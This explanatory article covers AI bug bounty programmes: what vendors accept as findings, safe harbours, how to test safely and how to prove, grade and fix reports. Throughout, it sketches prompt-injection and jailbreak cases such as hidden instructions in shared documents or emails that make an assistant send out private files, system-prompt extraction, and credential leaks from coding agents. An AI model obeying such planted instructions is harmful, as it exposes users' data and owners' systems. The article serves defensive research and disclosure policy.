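Most of the detailed scopes accept a finding when input that an attacker controls crosses a security boundary and affects someone else, though companies word this rule differently. A security boundary separates what a person or program may read, change or run from what it may not. One example is the boundary between two customers' accounts.

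Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in October 2026, normally pays nothing for a prompt injection that has no security impact on anyone but the attacker. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered its AI products until October 2025, accepted injections that a victim could not see and that changed the victim's account, but not jailbreaks in the researcher's own session. 0DIN's *Program Scope*, the rules of a bounty for generative AI, covers application flaws that let an attacker read, write or run something through the application without permission. Flaws that affect only the model's output go to a separate track.

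The party harmed by a flaw can be the vendor itself. Vendors nearly always accept reports of model extraction because an attacker who copies a private model takes valuable property from them, even though hardly any customer would notice.

Four findings show how the test works in practice.

**A chatbot insults its own user.** A customer goads the shop's assistant until it replies with abuse. This fails the test because it affects only the person who typed the messages, and the assistant has revealed and changed nothing. OpenAI (2026) gives rude language as an example of a jailbreak that does not qualify for its safety bounty. The case would be stronger if a rival seller had hidden text in a product review that made the assistant insult every customer who asked about the product, because the attacker would then be affecting other people. Many owners would probably still treat the harm as minor.

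**A system prompt leaks.** A customer persuades a shop's assistant to repeat its hidden instructions. If they only tell the assistant to be polite and recommend the spring sale, the leak harms nobody, even though the shop wanted them kept private. Microsoft lists attempts to extract the system prompt among the findings that typically earn no bounty. Google accepted them under its earlier rules only if the prompt contained sensitive information. If the shop had put a database password in the prompt, the researcher should report the exposed password as the main finding. Owners can also decide that certain hidden text is valuable in itself. OpenAI, for example, accepts reports of model answers that reveal proprietary information about how its models reason, even if no user is harmed.

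**A document makes an assistant send out a colleague's files.** An outsider shares a document that contains hidden instructions. When an employee asks an assistant to summarise it, the assistant finds a colleague's files, which the employee has permission to open, and sends them to the outsider. This is the clearest pass of the four cases because the attacker controls the document, the files leave the company, and the colleague did nothing to cause it. OpenAI's safety bounty covers this attack if it works at least half the time. Under Google's current programme, stealing sensitive data from a major product can earn up to $15,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

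Even so, companies sometimes misclassify clear cases. A researcher known as Wunderwuzzi showed that a prompt injection could make Anthropic's assistant, Claude, collect a user's private data and upload it to the attacker's account. According to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*, Anthropic first called this a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability, then acknowledged that such leaks were in scope. The first answer makes sense only if one considers the mechanism, a model following the wrong instructions, and ignores the outcome, which was data theft.

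Accepted findings may not earn much either. Aonan Guan, another researcher, used prompt injections to get AI coding tools to reveal passwords and access keys. Anthropic paid $100, GitHub $500 and Google an undisclosed amount, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*.

**An open model endpoint runs up costs.** An endpoint is an address at which software accepts requests. If the shop's proxy forwards requests to the model supplier without checking who sent them, a stranger could use it as a free chatbot at the shop's expense. Programmes accept this finding as missing authentication because the stranger is using a paid service without permission, even though no customer's data leaks. Microsoft offers up to $20,000 for authentication flaws in Copilot.

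The same problem could be rejected if the researcher described it differently. If the report says that the proxy does not limit the number of requests, many owners will treat it as a minor configuration problem or as denial of service, which means overloading a system until others cannot use it. Anthropic excludes both denial of service and rate-limit problems at endpoints that require no login. Piao and colleagues found only two references to excessive resource use, one in scope and one out. If the shop deliberately offers the assistant to visitors without accounts, strangers cross no boundary by using it, and the researcher can report only the missing limit.

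### How the major programmes compare

The large AI companies agree on most of this test but divide their programmes differently. The table covers their public bounties, but not the private ones that some run for jailbreaks.

| Programme | What it mainly covers | Notable exclusions | Where content problems go |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security | Flaws in OpenAI's software, services and data | Model answers without a separate security impact (2024 rules) | An online form (2024 rules) |
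| OpenAI safety | Hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information, ways round account bans | Jailbreaks | Considered case by case if there is a direct path to harm |
| Google AI | Changes to a victim's account, data theft, model theft, persistent denial of service | Jailbreaks and other content issues | Feedback tools inside each product |
| Microsoft Copilot | Fourteen types of flaw, mostly conventional | System prompt leaks, denial of service, injection that harms only the attacker | Microsoft's security portal, as "AI derived harm" |
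| Anthropic security | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations, denial of service | A separate email address |

OpenAI has the most divided arrangement. Its policy on assigning CVE identifiers (OpenAI, 2025) defines a technical vulnerability as one that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data, meaning that an attacker could read something secret, alter something, or stop it from working. These flaws belong in the security bounty. Critical flaws in its main products can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and exceptional ones up to $100,000 before bonuses, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026).

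OpenAI added its safety bounty in March 2026 for abuses that cause real harm but don't meet the usual definition of a vulnerability. It covers hijacked agents, OpenAI agents that perform forbidden actions at scale on the company's own website, and ways to evade a suspension. SecurityWeek reported a top reward of $7,500 at launch.

OpenAI's staff can move a report between the company's safety and security bounties, which may make a large difference to the payout. The company lists theft of a user's data through a hijacked agent under safety, although it is also a breach of confidentiality, and sends reports about users exceeding their permissions to the security bounty. A researcher who finds that a hidden instruction lets an attacker open someone else's files could reasonably argue for either.

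Google, by contrast, combined its rules. It had handled many AI reports through a programme for abuse, the misuse of features that otherwise work as intended. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, announced a single AI programme with one set of reward tables for abuse and security. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists eight categories of flaw, headed by attacks that change a victim's account or data. These can earn $20,000 in leading products such as Search and Gemini, or up to $30,000 with bonuses for novelty and a good report.

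Press accounts seem to conflict on whether Google's bug bounty covers prompt injection. SecurityWeek lists it as out of scope, along with jailbreaks, while TechRadar lists it among the accepted flaws. The most likely explanation is that Google excludes injections that only change an answer and pays for the effects of other injections. An injection that deletes a victim's calendar would count as an attack on the victim's account, whatever the researcher called the method.

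On Microsoft's price list, a critical flaw that lets an attacker run code can earn $30,000. The two AI-specific types, "inference manipulation" (steering a model's responses) and "inferential information disclosure" (working out hidden information from those responses), earn at most $8,000. The Copilot bounty covers personal accounts. For the workplace version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft ran a bounty in February and March 2026 that was open only to participants in a live hacking event. It still published the scope, including the same exclusion for injections that harm only the attacker.

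When Anthropic (2026) made its security bounty public, it closed its unpaid disclosure programme to new reports and directed researchers to the bounty. The bounty's scope is unusually specific about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. If a user turns on a mode that lets the agent edit files without asking, and other software on the computer then runs one of those files, Anthropic holds the user responsible and does not consider it a vulnerability, because the user granted the permission. A researcher might still see this as an obvious route for an attack.

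Microsoft and Anthropic both make exceptions for flaws they are already working on. Microsoft may decline to pay for a pattern of vulnerability while it investigates a broad fix. Anthropic warns that it will probably close reports about bypassing Claude Code's permission prompts as duplicates, because it is preparing a general fix. These exceptions avoid the waste of paying many people for examples of one known problem, but nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection, so an exception that lasts until the investigation ends could last for years. Anthropic names the affected feature in advance. Microsoft's scope gives researchers who test Copilot no comparable warning, so they may do the work before they learn of the exception.

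### The argument over content problems

Nearly all these companies exclude harmful answers, false answers and ordinary jailbreaks from their public security bounties. They give several reasons, some more convincing than others.

The most common reason for rejecting a finding is that it affects only the researcher who reports it. Brown and Jaycox explain in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (2024) that a jailbreak usually changes only the researcher's own session, which makes its impact hard to judge. Eight vendors in Piao and colleagues' sample likewise cited a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven regarded the behaviour as expected from a language model.

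Bounties also depend on paying the first person to report each flaw. Brown and Jaycox point out that this is difficult with jailbreaks. Two researchers may use different stories to obtain the same forbidden answer, and it is unclear whether they have found one flaw or two. The number of such stories may be unlimited, so a company that paid for each one could spend a great deal without making its model noticeably safer.

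In its 2024 security bounty rules, OpenAI argued that model safety issues are not separate bugs that engineers can fix directly, and that they often need substantial research. Google says a bounty report is the wrong format for them. Kotsovinos and Flynn say that feedback tools inside a product automatically record details, such as the model version and the user's context, that the safety team needs to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model.

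These arguments justify keeping most content problems out of an ordinary bounty, but the claim that nobody else is affected has a serious gap because it counts only the product's other users as possible victims. If someone uses a jailbreak to get instructions for a biological weapon, the people at risk may never have used the product. A distressed person may also receive dangerous advice without any attacker being involved. The boundary test misses this harm, however serious, because it was designed to catch attackers.

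The bounties that OpenAI and Anthropic have run for universal jailbreaks also show that companies can solve the problem of duplicates when they want to. A fixed set of questions gives the company a clear standard for success and makes one successful prompt much more valuable than many isolated exceptions. OpenAI has turned its biology bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* separately invited people who had come across universal jailbreaks for biological threats on public forums to report them.

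This approach works for a few extreme dangers that a company can define in advance. A fixed test for bad medical advice would be much harder to write, because the harm depends on who is asking and what they do next.

Brown and Jaycox sum up the feedback Google received from academics and bug hunters as "do more", and say that the team would keep reviewing its scope and offer grants to selected researchers to study jailbreaks. Google still excluded jailbreaks from the AI programme it launched ten months later. Google's own first-year results give the researchers some support. It received more than 140 reports about generative AI, and about one in six led a product team to make a change, roughly the same rate as for its bounties as a whole. AI reports were therefore about as useful as others, at least under a scope that already excluded jailbreaks.

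Piao and colleagues matched 320 publicly reported AI incidents to vendors in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of these incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted such problems as vulnerabilities. The comparison probably overstates the mismatch, because the incidents come largely from news reports and journalists are more likely to hear about an offensive chatbot than about a data leak that a company quietly repaired. It also doesn't follow that a bounty would have prevented the incidents. The researchers recommend that vendors set up separate safety reporting, monitor trends and share data with outsiders, but they don't ask vendors to put content problems in scope.

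Handling harmful answers outside the security bounty seems right, provided that somebody reads the reports. The alternative channels in the study paid nothing, so a researcher who clicks a feedback button has less reason to write a careful account than one who hopes for a bounty. The large laboratories at least have safety teams to receive the feedback. A shop that has added an assistant to its website may have only a customer service address and a security bounty that excludes content problems. It could start with a separate form for harmful answers and assign one employee to read the submissions.

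## What testers may do, and what happens when they see other people's data

A researcher can break the law even while looking for a flaw that is in scope. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation, and lets the victim sue. Many other countries have similar laws. Programme owners therefore often publish a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and follow the stated rules.

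### How a safe harbour works

GitHub's bounty has a typical legal safe harbour. GitHub declares that research within its rules is "authorized" under the CFAA, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) and similar laws. It promises not to sue or call the police over accidental or good-faith violations. It also gives up any DMCA claim against researchers who bypass protections on its in-scope products, and waives the parts of its site rules that would forbid the testing. *Safe Harbor*, a clause from the disclose.io project that any company can copy, contains much the same elements.

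The authorisation matters most in criminal law, because the offence depends on a lack of permission. The waiver removes the owner's copyright claims, and the exemption from the site rules stops the owner from treating the test as a breach of contract.

But an owner can only give away its own rights. If a researcher tests the online shop's assistant, the shop cannot bind:

- **The model supplier.** The test prompts run on the supplier's computers, through the shop's account. If the supplier's terms forbid attempts to get round its safeguards, it could suspend that account or pursue the researcher. HackerOne's customer terms make the customer responsible for having the necessary rights when it asks for tests on another company's software or infrastructure, so the shop should check with its supplier before it invites anyone.
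- **Another customer.** A person whose private messages leak during a test has promised nothing, and may complain to a regulator or sue.
- **A prosecutor.** The shop can promise not to report the researcher, but it cannot decide whom the state charges. Its written authorisation would still be useful evidence for the defence.

GitHub partly addresses the first problem by passing a report's contents to an affected company only after telling the researcher and getting the company's written commitment not to take legal action. It withholds the researcher's identity unless the researcher agrees in writing to share it.

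Owners and platforms disagree about who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. GitHub reserves that decision for itself, though it gives weight to whether the researcher asked first. In 2024 the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* found similar wording at Meta and Anthropic, and warned that it could deter honest research. Under HackerOne's guidance, neither side should decide alone, and an owner may not withdraw the protection after the event. But the two standard statements that HackerOne's customers adopt do not include those principles. A researcher who is unsure about a test should get the owner's permission in writing.

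### HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research

In November, HackerOne (2022) launched its Gold Standard Safe Harbor for conventional security research. Its definition of research covers work on "a security flaw or vulnerability", which leaves out some AI testing. Someone who checks whether the shop's assistant gives dangerous medical advice, or treats customers differently by race, may not be looking for a security flaw. In January, HackerOne (2026) added the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor to cover such work. Owners can adopt either statement or both.

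The table compares HackerOne's *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement* with HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, clause by clause.

| Clause | Security research (2022) | AI research (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Protected activity | Accessing a computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability | Accessing or using an AI system to test, evaluate, investigate or correct a potential flaw, vulnerability or "unintended outcome" |
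| Avoiding harm | The researcher must work in a way designed to avoid harm | The same |
| Use of the results | Mainly to make that class of product or service, or its users, safer | Mainly to make the AI system, or its users, safer |
| Conditions | A good-faith effort to follow the programme's rules, while the programme is active | The owner owns or controls the AI system, and the researcher reports to the owner while the programme is active |
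| Terms of service | The owner waives restrictions that conflict with good-faith research | The owner exempts the research from restrictions that would interfere with it, "on a limited basis" |
| Legal action | The owner will not sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing protections on in-scope applications | The same, for the in-scope AI system |
| Action by someone else | The owner will make it known that the research was in good faith | The same, if the researcher asks and the owner has the information |
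| Examples of bad faith | None | Withholding findings until paid, needless damage, taking sensitive data, copying the system to build a competitor |
| Third parties | Not bound | Not bound |
| Doubtful cases | Ask the owner first | Ask the owner first |

The newer statement's main gain is in the first row, where "unintended outcome" is broad enough to cover biased answers, jailbreaks and bad advice. Elsewhere it is slightly narrower. Read literally, it protects only research that the researcher reports, so it doesn't cover someone who tests for a week, finds no flaw and files no report. An owner would have little reason to pursue that person, but the gap would be easy to close.

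The words "owned or controlled" are harder to apply when a company rents its model. A single hostile message may test both the supplier's model and the shop's own tools, by getting past the model's training and then triggering a refund. The shop can safely authorise the attempt on its refund tool, but it is unclear whether it controls enough of the system to authorise the attempt on the model, and the statement provides no test for deciding.

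Adopting either statement does not change the programme's scope, so a shop can promise not to sue over jailbreak research while refusing to pay for it. This is reasonable if the owner wants to hear about such problems but cannot afford to reward them.

Many owners have adopted neither. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by the maker of an automated testing tool, found the Gold Standard statement in only 171 (29%) of the 590 programmes that an ordinary researcher's account could see on HackerOne in May 2026. That share should rise, because HackerOne now turns the statement on by default for new programmes. The audit did not count the AI statement, which is optional. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that none of seven leading AI developers offered comprehensive protection to outside testers.

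### American law on hacking and copyright

In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. Its definition of such research is almost identical to the one in HackerOne's Gold Standard statement, and it has the same gap. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI. The policy also governs only federal prosecutors, so states can still bring charges under their own laws and companies can still sue.

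Copyright law creates a second risk. Section 1201 of the DMCA generally makes it unlawful to circumvent a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, including software, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's 2024 final rule. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. An existing exemption covers good-faith security research.

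The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) records a petition for a new exemption for research into bias in generative AI. HackerOne, academic researchers and others wanted it to cover "trustworthiness" more widely, including discriminatory or sexual output, because they feared that the security exemption would not cover this work. Supporters said that researchers often have to get round account requirements, request limits and prompt filters, and that they were avoiding some projects for fear of losing their accounts or facing legal action.

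Opponents included the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, which worried that the exemption would cover any disc player with AI in it. Their better argument was that the researchers' real obstacle was the companies' terms of service, which an exemption from copyright law would not override.

The Register largely agreed with that argument and recommended refusing the exemption. She accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. But she found that researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their online systems, and that the techniques described were unlikely to fall under section 1201. The Justice Department's computer crime section had written to stress the value of the research, and Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reported that the federal telecommunications agency had recommended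 a different outcome.

The refusal hurts researchers less than it might seem to, because they don't need an exemption to type a hostile prompt into a chat window if doing so does not circumvent an access control. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* takes this view, but warns that breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security probably remains unlawful. A court could also disagree with the Register. For someone testing a chat assistant, an exemption from the owner's terms of service probably matters more than the owner's copyright waiver.

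The next round has begun. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the Register intends to renew every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which must go through the full procedure. The security research exemption should therefore continue until October 2030. The office will take comments on requests for new or wider exemptions until March 2027.

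### The British comparison

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access an offence, with no specific defence for good-faith research. In a 2020 survey by the CyberUp Campaign, which wants to change the Act, 80% of security professionals said they worried about prosecution for doing their jobs, according to Computer Weekly. People who worry about the law may have been more likely to respond. Digital Watch's *UK Home Office's new vulnerability reporting policy creates legal risks* also described fears that people who report flaws to the Home Office through HackerOne could face prosecution even if they follow its rules.

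Reform has been slow. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a "statutory defence" for researchers who meet certain safeguards, which the CyberUp Campaign's *Security Minister* (2025) welcomed as a breakthrough. In May 2026 Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, told The Record that the proposal was "much narrower" than researchers had hoped. Members of the House of Lords from several parties then proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to make ministers report within a year on whether researchers need a defence. *Policy Pulse* (2026), disclose.io's weekly bulletin, reported in early September that the committee had not yet reached the amendment.

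An invited researcher in Britain still faces less legal risk than an uninvited one. The offence requires unauthorised access, so a clear written invitation from the owner can show that access was permitted, at least to systems the owner controls.

### Testing an LLM integration safely

HackerOne forbids exploiting a flaw further than necessary to show its impact, and Anthropic allows only the actions "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. When an assistant can read private data and use tools, the best way to respect these limits is to set up the test so that only the researcher's own data can leak.

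A disclose.io template, *draft core terms GLOBAL*, lets researchers interact only with test accounts that they own or have the holder's explicit permission to use. To check whether the shop's assistant leaks data between customers, a researcher could open two accounts, write an invented phrase in the order notes of the second, and use the first to try to get the assistant to reveal it. If the phrase appears, data has crossed between the accounts. A long random phrase works better than an ordinary name and address, which the model could guess.

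The same method works for indirect prompt injection. The researcher fills a test inbox with made-up emails, sends it one that contains a hidden instruction, asks the assistant for a summary and checks whether anything arrives at another address they control. Planting the instruction in a public product review would be much riskier, since the assistant might follow it while serving a real customer. The shop could instead create a test product that customers can't see.

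Testing an assistant's tools requires extra care because the tools have real effects. To show that the assistant issues refunds it shouldn't, a tester could ask the owner first, then request the smallest possible refund on their own order. A test that reads a planted record is safer than one that changes or deletes anything.

Each message also costs the shop money, since suppliers usually charge for the text their models process. A model's answers vary, so a convincing report may need many runs, but HackerOne prohibits excessive traffic unless the owner has authorised it. The researcher and the owner can agree on a number of runs in advance. By default, pwnkit's tool sends at most two requests a second when it checks a finding. Such a limit protects the shop's servers better than its budget, because one request with a long document attached can cost more than many short ones, and an agent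 may call the model repeatedly to answer a single message. One short message is enough to prove that the shop's proxy accepts requests from strangers.

Suppose instead that the assistant reveals a database password from its system prompt. HackerOne considers it unsafe to test with unreported credentials, so the researcher has to report the password first and may then ask for permission to continue. The shop can check the password safely itself, whereas even a quick login by the researcher could set off the shop's emergency response, and staff would have to treat it as a real attack until they found out otherwise.

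Automated tools make all these mistakes easier to commit at speed. HackerOne does not allow "hackbots", its name for automated hacking agents, to run fully autonomously. A human expert has to investigate and confirm each finding before submitting it, and the operator answers for whatever the tool does. Individual owners may be stricter. pwnkit classified the 590 programmes as follows:

| Policy on automated testing | Programmes | Share |
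|---|---|---|
| Bans it | 131 | 22% |
| Discourages or restricts it | 198 | 34% |
| Does not mention it | 259 | 44% |
| Expressly allows it | 2 | 0.3% |

pwnkit sorted the policies by searching for words such as "scanner" and "automated", so it may have misread some of them. Still, the tiny number that expressly allow automation suggests that researchers should ask before using an agent.

Checking findings before submission is also too late to prevent some harm. By then, an unsupervised agent may have opened a thousand customer records to demonstrate a flaw. Human approval is more useful before the agent changes data, uses a tool with real effects or opens a record outside the test accounts.

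### When the assistant returns a stranger's record

Planted data lowers the risk but cannot remove it. Suppose the shop also sells prescription medicines. A researcher asks about their own test order, and the assistant replies with another person's name, date of birth and antidepressant prescription.

A researcher who sees another person's data should stop testing at once. IBM requires testers who come across sensitive data to end the test, notify the company immediately and tell nobody else. The disclose.io template has a similar rule that mentions health information. The researcher should not ask follow-up questions about the person or resend the prompt to see whose data appears next.

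Language models can invent convincing details, so a tester may not know whether the person in the answer exists. Searching for the name online or contacting the person to find out would intrude further on someone who may be real. The shop can check by comparing the answer with its own records.

Stopping early conflicts with the demand for reproducible reports, since a triager may close a leak seen only once as "not applicable". The researcher could report the single case immediately, explain why the testing stopped, and offer to reproduce the leak between two test accounts with planted data. If the leak can't be reproduced, the owner should search its logs for the original conversation before closing the report. Penalising researchers for stopping early gives others a reason to collect more people's data.

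The researcher should keep only what the shop needs to find the event: the time, the test account, the prompt, any conversation number and a description of the kinds of data that appeared. A screenshot can help if the researcher masks the private details first. HackerOne asks researchers to avoid copying personal data, to redact private details not needed to show the impact, and to upload sensitive evidence only to the report, never to an outside hosting service. In this case the researcher can mask the name, the date of birth and the drug, and leave the field labels to show that the assistant returned a medical record. A solid block in a flattened image is safer than blurring, which software can sometimes reverse. A published report needs stricter masking because anyone can read it.

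Even after a researcher deletes their screenshots, copies of the record may remain in the test account's chat history, in a cloud backup or in the program they use to record web traffic. If an AI agent ran the test, the supplier of the agent's model may also hold a copy. The researcher may be unable to delete that copy, so the owner needs to know about it.

Deleting everything immediately best protects the stranger's privacy, but it could destroy the only evidence if the shop keeps no logs. A reasonable compromise is to ask the shop straight away what it needs, keep essential evidence encrypted until it replies, then delete the rest and confirm the deletion in writing.

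### Whether the owner has to notify anyone

The shop now has to decide whether it has had a data breach. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to, among other things, unauthorised disclosure of personal data or access to it. The company responsible must tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, the company must generally tell the people affected too. Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed limiting reports to regulators to high-risk breaches and allowing 96 hours to make them.

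The United States has no single equivalent. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to most pharmacies, doctors and health insurers, and to the contractors that handle patient data for them. It treats an impermissible disclosure as a breach unless the company can show a low probability that the data was compromised. The company has to consider how sensitive the data was, who received it, whether that person viewed it and how far the company has reduced the risk. Patients must be told about a breach within 60 days. State laws cover many other businesses, but their definitions vary. Separate laws require the makers of some products to report exploited vulnerabilities, whether or not personal data leaked.

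People disagree about whether an invited researcher's access is a breach. HackerOne's guidance calls the law uncertain and argues that a clear safe harbour may help, since many privacy laws distinguish authorised from unauthorised activity. An older version added that unauthorised activity may contribute to a regulator's finding of a breach. The comparison with hired penetration testers supports this argument, since they often see real customer data under contract and few people would call each sighting a breach. California's breach law also makes an exception when a company's employee or agent acquires data in good faith for the company's purposes, although it is debatable whether a bounty hunter is an agent.

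The safe harbours themselves weaken this argument. The shop authorised the researcher to test its assistant, but its rules also required the researcher to avoid other people's data and to stop on seeing any. It is therefore hard to maintain that the shop authorised the disclosure of this prescription, and the customer did not agree to it. HackerOne also has a commercial interest in reassuring companies that invited testing will not create breaches, because it sells access to researchers.

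According to guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, a breach has still occurred even if the company can trust the recipient to return or delete the data. But the risk may then be low enough that the company need not notify anyone. An identified researcher who stopped at one record, masked it and confirmed its deletion fits the description of a trusted recipient fairly well, unlike an anonymous stranger who downloaded 5,000 records and won't answer questions. The shop would be wise to record the event as a breach, assess the risk and write down its reasons, rather than rely on the safe harbour to argue that no breach occurred.

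An owner can argue that the 72 hours began only when its staff confirmed the leak, but regulators expect it to investigate promptly. Leaving a report in a triage queue for a week is therefore a legal risk. The researcher can help by stating in the report's title that the flaw exposed personal data.

Other customers may also have seen leaked data before the researcher did. If the assistant returned a stranger's prescription in answer to an ordinary question, it may have done the same for customers who had no authorisation and no duty to delete what they saw. The shop has to search its logs for those cases, and a safe harbour does not help with them. If it has kept no logs, it will struggle to show that the risk was low.

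Paying a bounty does not remove the duty to notify. In 2016 two hackers downloaded data on about 57 million Uber users and drivers and demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty programme and had them sign non-disclosure agreements, which falsely stated that they had taken no data. In 2022 a US jury convicted Joseph Sullivan, the company's former security chief, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony. The hackers were extortionists, not good-faith researchers, but the owner of a private programme can also use a payment and a confidentiality agreement to keep a leak quiet. The researcher's promise of confidentiality does not excuse the owner from telling regulators or patients.

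## How a report is proved, graded and fixed

A language model's answers vary between runs, so the researcher has to repeat the test and record more about it than for a flaw in ordinary software. A triager can usually confirm a flaw in a login page, for example, by following the researcher's steps once.

### What a good report contains

In the earlier example, hidden text in an email makes the shop's assistant forward a customer's other emails. A report that the shop can act on would contain the following.

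| Item | In this example | Why the triager needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Whatever name the assistant displays, or "unknown" | The attack may fail on a later version |
| Access route | The website's chat window, logged in as a customer | The phone app may use a different model or system prompt |
| Date and time | 3 December, 14:05 UTC | The shop can find the conversation in its logs |
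| Settings | Mailbox connected, memory off, English | Each setting can change what the model receives |
| Full conversation | Every message from an empty chat, plus the hostile email | Earlier messages affect later answers |
| Attempts and successes | Ten attempts, six successes | A single screenshot cannot show how often the attack works |
| Effect on a victim | A planted phrase arrived at an outside address | An assistant may say it has sent an email when it hasn't |

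A researcher testing another company's product often can't see which version of the model is running, but if the report gives the exact time of the test, the company can look it up. According to tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026), a finding against April's version of a model may not reproduce on May's, so companies should say in advance how they will treat findings against retired versions. Otherwise a company could leave a report unread for a month, discover the supplier has updated the model, and close the report as impossible to reproduce.

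Owners want detail, but long forms discourage researchers. Among the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd had seven fields and the one at MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Their own form has up to 30 fields, six of them required. Only two of the 12 systems ask whether the flaw is already public, although recipients said they need to know this to set priorities. Money may encourage fuller reports. Microsoft, for example, considers completeness when it sets its Copilot bounties.

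### How many attempts prove a flaw

Under OpenAI's safety bounty, a prompt injection that hijacks a user's agent must work at least 50% of the time. The announcement doesn't specify how many attempts to run. Six successes in ten attempts would seem to pass, but another ten might produce four successes or eight.

A confidence interval shows how much uncertainty remains. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. One common method, the Wilson interval, finds its two ends by solving this equation for the true success rate *p*:

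|0.6 − p| = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 10)

Here 0.6 is the observed rate, 10 is the number of attempts and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. The solutions, about 0.31 and 0.83, are the ends of the 95% confidence range for the attack's true success rate. Sixty successes in 100 attempts would narrow that range to about 0.50 to 0.69.

Ten attempts are therefore a poor test of a 50% threshold. An attack that works half the time will succeed four times or fewer, and so appear to fail, in 38% of such tests, while one that works 40% of the time will appear to pass in 37%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is above 50%, a researcher would need nine successes in ten attempts, 15 in 20 or 59 in 100. Demanding this of every report would be unreasonable, so the 50% figure works best as a rough guide.

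These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and that the researcher reports all of them. Each attempt should start in a new chat with memory turned off, and the researcher should decide the number of attempts in advance instead of stopping after a lucky run. A researcher who tries 30 wordings and keeps the best has probably picked one that succeeded partly by luck, so they should test it again and report only the new results.

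Requiring an attack to work at least 50% of the time saves triagers work. A triager who tries a 50% attack twice has a 75% chance of seeing it succeed, compared with 19% for an attack that works 10% of the time. But the less reliable attack can still be dangerous. If an attacker sends ten hostile emails and each has a 10% chance of hijacking the assistant, at least one will succeed about 65% of the time. Sending more emails takes almost no effort, so a 50% rule would reject some flaws that criminals could use.

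### When an owner can call a flaw fixed

Now suppose the shop changes its system prompt, and the researcher repeats the attack 20 times without success. If the attack still works at a rate *p*, the chance of 20 failures is (1 − p)^20. Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%, so the attack could still work about one time in seven.

The result does show that the change helped. Even if the original success rate had been only 31%, the bottom of the earlier interval, 20 failures in a row would have happened less than once in 1,000 such 20-attempt tests. The shop can say the attack has become much less reliable, but it would need far more evidence to say the attack no longer works.

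| Failures in a row | Highest success rate still possible (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 20 | 14% | Over 99.9% |
| 59 | 5% | 99% |
| 299 | 1% | 63% |

The table covers only the wording that the researcher tested, but an attacker would try others. The shop should also test wordings that its engineers did not use when they designed the fix. When it closes the report, it could record "no successes in 299 attempts, using five wordings, on the version of 3 December". The researcher learns much more from this than from the label "resolved", and anyone who repeats the test after a model update can compare the results.

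### Grading severity

Severity affects the size of the bounty and how quickly engineers respond. GitLab uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) for both. CVSS scores a flaw from 0 to 10 based on a set of standard questions, such as whether the attacker needs an account.

Bugcrowd instead sorts flaws by type and gives each type a starting priority, from P1 (most severe) to P5. Its *Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy* (2025) rated all prompt injection P1, whether it exposed medical records or only produced offensive text. Version 1.17, as reproduced in the software package *bugcrowd-vrt 1.17.0* on docs.rs, mostly grades AI flaws by their outcome. Since the *VRT Update (1.18)*, customers who opt in can also get suggested CVSS choices from the taxonomy.

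Microsoft has a separate severity table for AI systems. It grades a prompt injection by what the attacker gains and whether the victim has to do anything. The two companies agree about the theft of a valuable model but not about system prompts.

| Finding | Bugcrowd, version 1.17 | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Another user's private data leaks | P1, for personal data that crosses between customers | Critical if an injection needs no action by the victim, Important if it does |
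| Someone copies a confidential model | P1 | Critical |
| The system prompt leaks | P2 | Not a vulnerability |
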